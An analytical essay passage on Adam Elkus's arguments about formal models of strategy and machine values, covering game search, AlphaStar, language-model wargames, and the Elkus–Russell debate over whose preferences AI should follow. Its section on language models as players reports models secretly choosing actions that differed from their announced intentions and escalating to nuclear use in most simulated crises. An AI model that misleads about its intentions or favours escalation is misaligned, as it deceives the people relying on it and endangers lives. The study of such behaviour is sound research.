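The first part is the move's win rate so far. The second is a bonus for moves with few tries, scaled by a number *c* that the designer chooses. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has played 100 sample games. Move A has won 63 of 90, so it scores 0.70 + 0.23 = 0.93. Move B has won 5 of 10 and scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the program tries B next. B's bonus shrinks as the program tries it more, so if B keeps winning only half its games, the program returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried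 most often. None of these steps requires a human theory of what makes a position strong.

The example supports only part of Elkus's case. It shows that a program can play well without a plan, but the search is itself a formal procedure short enough to write on one page. AlphaGo, the strongest go program of the time, also used a neural network to evaluate positions.

The 2017 essay mostly narrows the 2015 article's claims rather than contradicting them. Elkus still accepted that algorithms can approximate creative strategy and still worked with computer models, but rejected the hope of finding one correct representation. A researcher can work within this limit by writing several programs that represent the same problem differently.

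The two texts conflict over the Lisp model of a campaign, in which rules turn knowledge and goals into action. If experts do not follow rules and mostly cite their plans afterwards, such a program describes what planners write down rather than how commanders fight. The conflict is weaker for war than for StarCraft because military staffs write plans and assign troops and supplies in advance, so a model of written plans captures something that affects events.

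### AlphaStar and human play

In the Ribbonfarm essay, Elkus doubted that scientists would grasp the essence of games like StarCraft even if they built a program that could beat people. DeepMind soon built such a program, AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). AlphaStar chose from about 10^26 possible actions at each step, with limits on how fast it could act.

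The researchers first trained neural networks to predict each action in recorded human games, which was enough to beat 84% of players. They then trained the networks to win as often as possible against a "league" of other versions, some of which served only to expose the main versions' weaknesses. Human games remained essential, since in smaller experiments the full method reached a rating of 1,540, compared with 149 without human data, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

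AlphaStar supports Elkus's doubt. Its designers rewarded it for winning, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) quotes the professional player Diego Schwimer saying the system has "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". The earlier version, which only imitated people, is a better candidate for a theory of human play. But what it learned is spread across the weights of a neural network, so a reader cannot pick out a mechanism and test it.

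A winning program can still help people study a game. Schwimer said AlphaStar's unusual play raised the question of how many of StarCraft's possibilities professionals had explored. In 2015, Elkus listed suggesting new hypotheses as one use of models.

### Language models as players

Language models can play a national leader without anyone first writing a theory of how leaders decide. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options, adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

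At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation.

Payne finds that these games support Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage. But the program's rules build in much of that conclusion. Each turn, the side that chose the higher rung of the escalation ladder generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, so a model that made a concession would normally lose territory. A large enough lead won the game. The rule does not fully explain the models' escalation, since GPT-5.2 was far more restrained under the same rule when there was no deadline.

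Other games have produced less violence. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, set two AI players in a border dispute between nuclear powers and let them choose their own goals. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. Their players also described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, so the difference from Payne's results may have more than one cause.

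Both experiments support Elkus's warning about hidden assumptions and the case for written rules. A reader can find the bias towards escalation in Payne's game because a formula decides who gains territory. In some wargames a language model also acts as the umpire. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that the model's wording then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin argues that no such game should inform military planning or policy without a safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can audit.

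Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people. Payne wants researchers to calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning before relying on them. Cohen (2026) writes in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how "weird" people are.

### What a model leaves out of the enemy

A program may also make a theory precise by dropping whatever is hard to encode. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue that modern armies increasingly fight a "one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy". Sensors record what the enemy does and software turns the records into targets, but the process leaves out why the enemy fights. Their examples include sensors that American forces used against North Vietnamese supply routes through Laos and that the enemy easily fooled.

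The criticism concerns targeting systems, and Elkus's proposal partly answers it. A symbolic model of an opponent can represent goals, beliefs and memories, which a sensor cannot record. Elkus also cites several critics of the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam.

But a model that includes goals may still represent them badly. In Payne's game, "territory" stands for influence, credibility, resources and alliances as well as land, and one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the game cannot represent a war in which both sides would gain from a settlement. A more detailed model could include such a war, but only if its author thought of the possibility.

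Armies may also ignore the details that a better model supplies. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde describe the Human Terrain Teams that the United States and its allies sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather cultural knowledge about the people there. Commanders largely set this knowledge aside as remote surveillance and targeting took over.

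## The dispute with Stuart Russell's defenders over machine values

In the 2016 Slate essay *How to Be Good*, Elkus asked which people's wants machines would act on. The essay criticized Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, who hoped to make AI "provably aligned" with human values. Two writers soon defended Russell, and Russell answered the essay himself in a book three years later.

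### What Russell had said

Elkus took Russell's views from an interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Russell worried that a machine might pursue a slightly wrong goal extremely well. One told only to make paperclips might turn the whole planet into a junkyard of them. Russell wanted machines to learn what people want, and thought one answer was inverse reinforcement learning. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by having a program watch someone's behaviour and work out what score the person seems to be trying to raise. A household robot that sees its owner stumble out of bed, grind some brown beans and look happier should learn that people value coffee in the morning. Russell added that books, films and the web hold a vast record of what people approve of and punish.

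The interviewer then asked about differences in human values. Elkus introduces Russell's answer with the reassurance "Not to fear", then quotes him as saying that machines "should err on the side of doing nothing" where values conflict. In Quanta Magazine, Russell first calls such differences "an intrinsic problem". He introduces the idea of doing nothing with "You could say", and adds, "That might be difficult." Elkus's quotation leaves out all three remarks, which makes a tentative suggestion read like a confident solution.

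Russell still doesn't explain in the interview who would settle such a conflict. He predicted a "values industry" and relied on market pressure, arguing that people would stop buying robots if one cooked the family cat because the fridge was empty. That pressure gives manufacturers a reason to avoid mistakes that horrify every customer, but much less reason to care about people who can't afford a robot or to find a fair answer where customers disagree.

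### Elkus's argument and Harry Collins

Elkus argues that social scientists learned twenty years earlier that intelligent machines always reflect the communities around them. The question is therefore "which humans ought to decide those values". Supporters of Donald Trump and of Bernie Sanders, for example, would give a machine different answers on many subjects. Elkus also cites the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, who showed that findings from experiments in rich Western democracies often do not hold elsewhere. A machine that learned "human" values from people in those democracies would learn the values of an unusual minority.

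The historical lesson comes from Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science. "Twenty years ago" roughly fits the date of his *Humans, machines, and the structure of knowledge* (1995), but the idea is older. In *Artificial experts* (1990), Collins argued that programmers cannot write down as symbols everything a community knows, and that machines get their abilities from the way people fit them into society. He had in mind the expert systems of the time, which used rules supplied by specialists. The specialists also knew when to break those rules, and had learned this by living among others who knew it. For example, someone who normally keeps to the right on a pavement will step left to let a pram past, but could not list every such exception in advance.

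In 1998 Collins named the missing ability "socialness". *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) defines it as the capacity to become socially fluent in one or more cultures. On this view, knowledge belongs to groups, and a person's brain mostly draws on the groups the person has joined.

Elkus applies Collins's theory to a Japanese robot that cares for old people. The robot can behave acceptably only because its programmers understand Japanese society, so Elkus finds talk of a machine's own values "frustratingly circular". The example supports the claim that a machine's manners come from particular people. But the programmers evidently taught the robot something, which counts against the claim in the essay's subtitle that "you can't teach human values" to AI. The theory describes where machines get their knowledge, so it can't settle who *ought* to decide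 how they behave. A reader could accept all of it and still want engineers, voters or the robot's owner to decide.

### The replies from Conn and Scherer

Within a week, the Future of Life Institute published one reply, Conn's *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (2016). Conn accuses Elkus of fabricating a position for Russell out of snippets from a single interview. Russell had told an audience at CERN that January that "values differ across individuals and cultures", and in 2015 had predicted that moral philosophy would become an important industry. Conn also objects to the remark that Russell should "brush up on his A.I. history", since Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook and, in Conn's view, had already learned from earlier failures.

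The CERN talk shows that Russell knew about the disagreement Elkus accused him of overlooking. The textbook is weaker evidence, because a person can know the history of AI thoroughly without having read or accepted a sociologist's criticism of it.

Conn and Elkus also disagree about what a machine could learn from films. Elkus asks whether it could learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, the silent film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. Conn replies that a machine could watch every film, read the reviews and follow how public reactions changed. That would help it describe who admired the film and who condemned it. But a machine that has to act, say by choosing films for a school, also needs a way to choose whose judgement to follow, because the reviewers disagree.

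Conn takes Elkus to mean that a white, well-off Western scientist has no right to work on machine values. Elkus had asked what gives such scientists the right to *determine* how a machine encodes them, which is a question about power rather than research. Conn answers that societies, officials, policy makers and the robot's owners will have to decide. These groups often want different things, and Conn does not propose a way to choose between them.

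Matt Scherer published the second reply on the blog Law and AI, and the Future of Life Institute reposted it. Scherer agrees that Elkus built straw men from old quotations, but thinks that Elkus "inadvertently makes some good points". Many people reject utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the greatest total well-being. Scherer mentions Ayn Rand, who put the individual first, and Pope John Paul II, who thought utilitarianism ignored the will of God. People with such views rarely attend conferences on AI safety. Academics, companies and lawyers hold separate meetings, and even the people at a joint meeting would not be a fair sample of humanity. Scherer suspects that Elkus and Russell disagree less than Elkus believed.

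### Russell's own answer

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell quotes Elkus's sentence about "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists" as an example of the most common misunderstanding of his work. In an endnote, he names the Slate essay and calls it a "misinterpretation" of a short interview. Russell says he does not want to install any single system of values. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and he imagines a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. The machine should also remain unsure of its predictions, because if it might be wrong about what people want, it has a reason to let them switch it off.

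Russell blames part of the confusion on the word "value". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, but in economics and AI, value means roughly how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise". He would therefore rather say "preferences". He also denies that a machine would copy the sins it observes, any more than criminologists become criminals. If a poorly paid official takes bribes to send his children to university, the machine should learn that he cares about their education and look for an honest way to help.

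This deals with the charge that Russell wanted to write his own morality into machines. It is less helpful when one person's preference can be met only by making someone else worse off. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reproduces an exchange in which the editor of Noema raised the plurality of values again. Russell replied that a machine adding up everyone's satisfaction would respect that plurality automatically. An action affecting only Chinese people or only Americans, he said, would reflect that group's preferences. If it affected both, somebody would have to make trade-offs, whether that was an AI system, the United Nations, Microsoft or God. Russell is right that trade-offs are unavoidable. But Microsoft and the United Nations would probably make different ones, which is why Elkus wanted to know who would choose.

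### Does a value function make a machine utilitarian?

Elkus claims that when Russell speaks of "tradeoffs" and "value functions", he assumes that a machine should be "an artificial utilitarian". In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation *s* is the total reward a machine can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | starting from s]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E means the average over possible outcomes if the machine behaves in a given way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for waking the household with the coffee grinder and gains 5 points one step later, when its owner gets the coffee. If γ is 0.9, the plan is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 points, more than the 0 points for standing still.

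The formula does not specify what earns points. A designer could award them for one owner's profits, for kept promises or for obedience to scripture. The machine is utilitarian only if its designer makes each reward the sum of everybody's well-being. Even then, a γ below 1 gives less weight to people who live later, which many utilitarians would reject. In the interview, Russell used the phrase loosely to mean whatever people want, which does not imply a moral theory either.

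Elkus has a point about trade-offs. If a machine loses 100 points for lying, it will lie whenever it expects to gain 101, and a person who thinks lying is always wrong would not accept that. The designer can avoid the problem by removing lies from the machine's list of possible actions. The prohibition is then a separate rule, and the score no longer represents all the machine's moral constraints.

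Elkus was right to suspect that Russell leaned towards utilitarianism, though wrong to read it into a technical term. In the 2019 book, Russell defends judging acts by their consequences and proposes, as a starting point, that machines give equal weight to everyone's preferences. He compares this with the utilitarian slogan about the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and discusses the objections to it at length.

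### Whose preferences count, and for how much

An invented example shows how Elkus's question differs from Russell's. A machine controls the lights in a park that 100 people live near. Sixty of them walk through the park and want the lights on at night, each with a preference strength of 1 point. The other 40 sleep beside it and want the lights off, each with a strength of 3 points.

| Rule | Lights on | Lights off | Machine's choice |
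|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60 votes | 40 votes | On |
| Add up the points | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 3 = 120 | Off |
| Add up the points, but misread each 3 as 1 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 1 = 40 | On |

The first two rules give opposite results from the same accurate information. Watching the residents for another year would not show which rule is right. The machine could ask them which rule they prefer, but somebody would then have to choose a rule for counting their answers. This is the problem Elkus raises, and Elkus is correct that "no amount of data-driven algorithms is going to solve it".

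In the last row, everyone has agreed to add up the points, but the machine still leaves the lights on because it underestimates how badly 40 people want to sleep. Nobody chose that outcome, and settling who should have power over the machine would not correct it, so Russell's technical problem is real too.

More data does not always correct such an error. Russell describes a robot that assumes a paperclip and a staple are together worth a dollar to its owner, and that the paperclip is worth at least 25 cents. It offers her four paperclips for one staple. Suppose she really values a paperclip at 10 cents and a staple at 90. She refuses, because four paperclips are worth only 40 cents to her. But the robot assumes they are worth at least a dollar to her and the staple at most 75 cents, so her refusal looks like a mistake. That mistake is smallest if a paperclip is worth exactly 25 cents, so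 each further refusal makes the robot more certain of that figure, and it never considers 10 cents. The robot's error began with a programmer's assumption about what people could possibly want, which is close to what Elkus had learned from Collins.

Points are also hard to compare between people. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that nobody can tell whether one mind feels things a thousand times more strongly than another. In Russell's illustration, Alice might rate a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or at +1,000 and −1,000. Either way she would give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so nobody can tell the scale from her choices. The park residents' 3s may therefore mean no more than the walkers' 1s. Russell, who is less pessimistic than Jevons, suggests comparing brain responses or asking how many minutes each person would wait to get what they want. Such measures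 could narrow the range of possible scales, though the second assumes that a minute's wait is equally burdensome to everyone.

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's satisfaction. He proved that a machine must maximise a weighted sum of it if everyone involved is rational and shares the same factual beliefs, and if the machine must be indifferent between two outcomes whenever everybody else is. The proof doesn't fix the weights. In the park, the lights stay on if each walker counts for more than twice as much as each sleeper. Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should use equal weights, which is a moral claim about whose interests matter.

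Giving everyone's preferences equal weight still leaves exceptions to decide. Harsanyi wanted to ignore the preferences of people who enjoy the suffering of others, and Russell accepts that machines may need to treat such people differently. Most readers would agree. But someone has to distinguish cruel preferences from merely unpopular ones, and they cannot do that by observing behaviour.

Russell also doubts that anyone would buy a perfectly impartial machine. In his example, a tired woman comes home and asks her robot for dinner, but it says it is leaving for Somalia, where people need help more. Russell concludes that a robot will need some loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what the owner paid. On those terms, people with more money would have more influence over machines, so Russell's own proposal raises Elkus's question about economic power.

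### Who writes the values now

Language models changed the practical side of the dispute, because they learn from huge amounts of text that no single community wrote. Collins accepts that this is much closer to human socialisation than the old method of writing rules. But children first learn right from wrong, and true from false, in a small group of people they trust, while a language model starts with text from across the internet. Companies correct the model afterwards by training it on people's rankings or labels of its answers. Some of the people who labelled toxic text for OpenAI worked for a contractor in Kenya.

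Collins calls this correction a return of GOFAI. That overstates the resemblance, because the rankings adjust a neural network and nobody writes the resulting behaviour as a rule. Collins's political point does not depend on the label. In 2023 OpenAI said it wanted its models to reflect "a wide swath of users' values" and would seek public input on the limits. Collins answered that someone must still decide what the model is taught and who counts as "the public", and that the wealthy founders of AI companies appeared to be the ones deciding.

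The companies have since published much of what they want their models to value. OpenAI's staff maintain the Model Spec, first released in 2024, which ranks the company's rules first, then instructions from businesses that use its models, then instructions from ordinary users. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Its main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher on the company's staff, and it puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. Employees of these two American companies still make the choices, but outsiders can now read and criticise them, which they could not do with the hypothetical machines of 2016.

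In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. They mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. The survey gave people outside the company real influence on the text, but OpenAI chose the questions, combined the answers and decided which disagreements would lead to changes.
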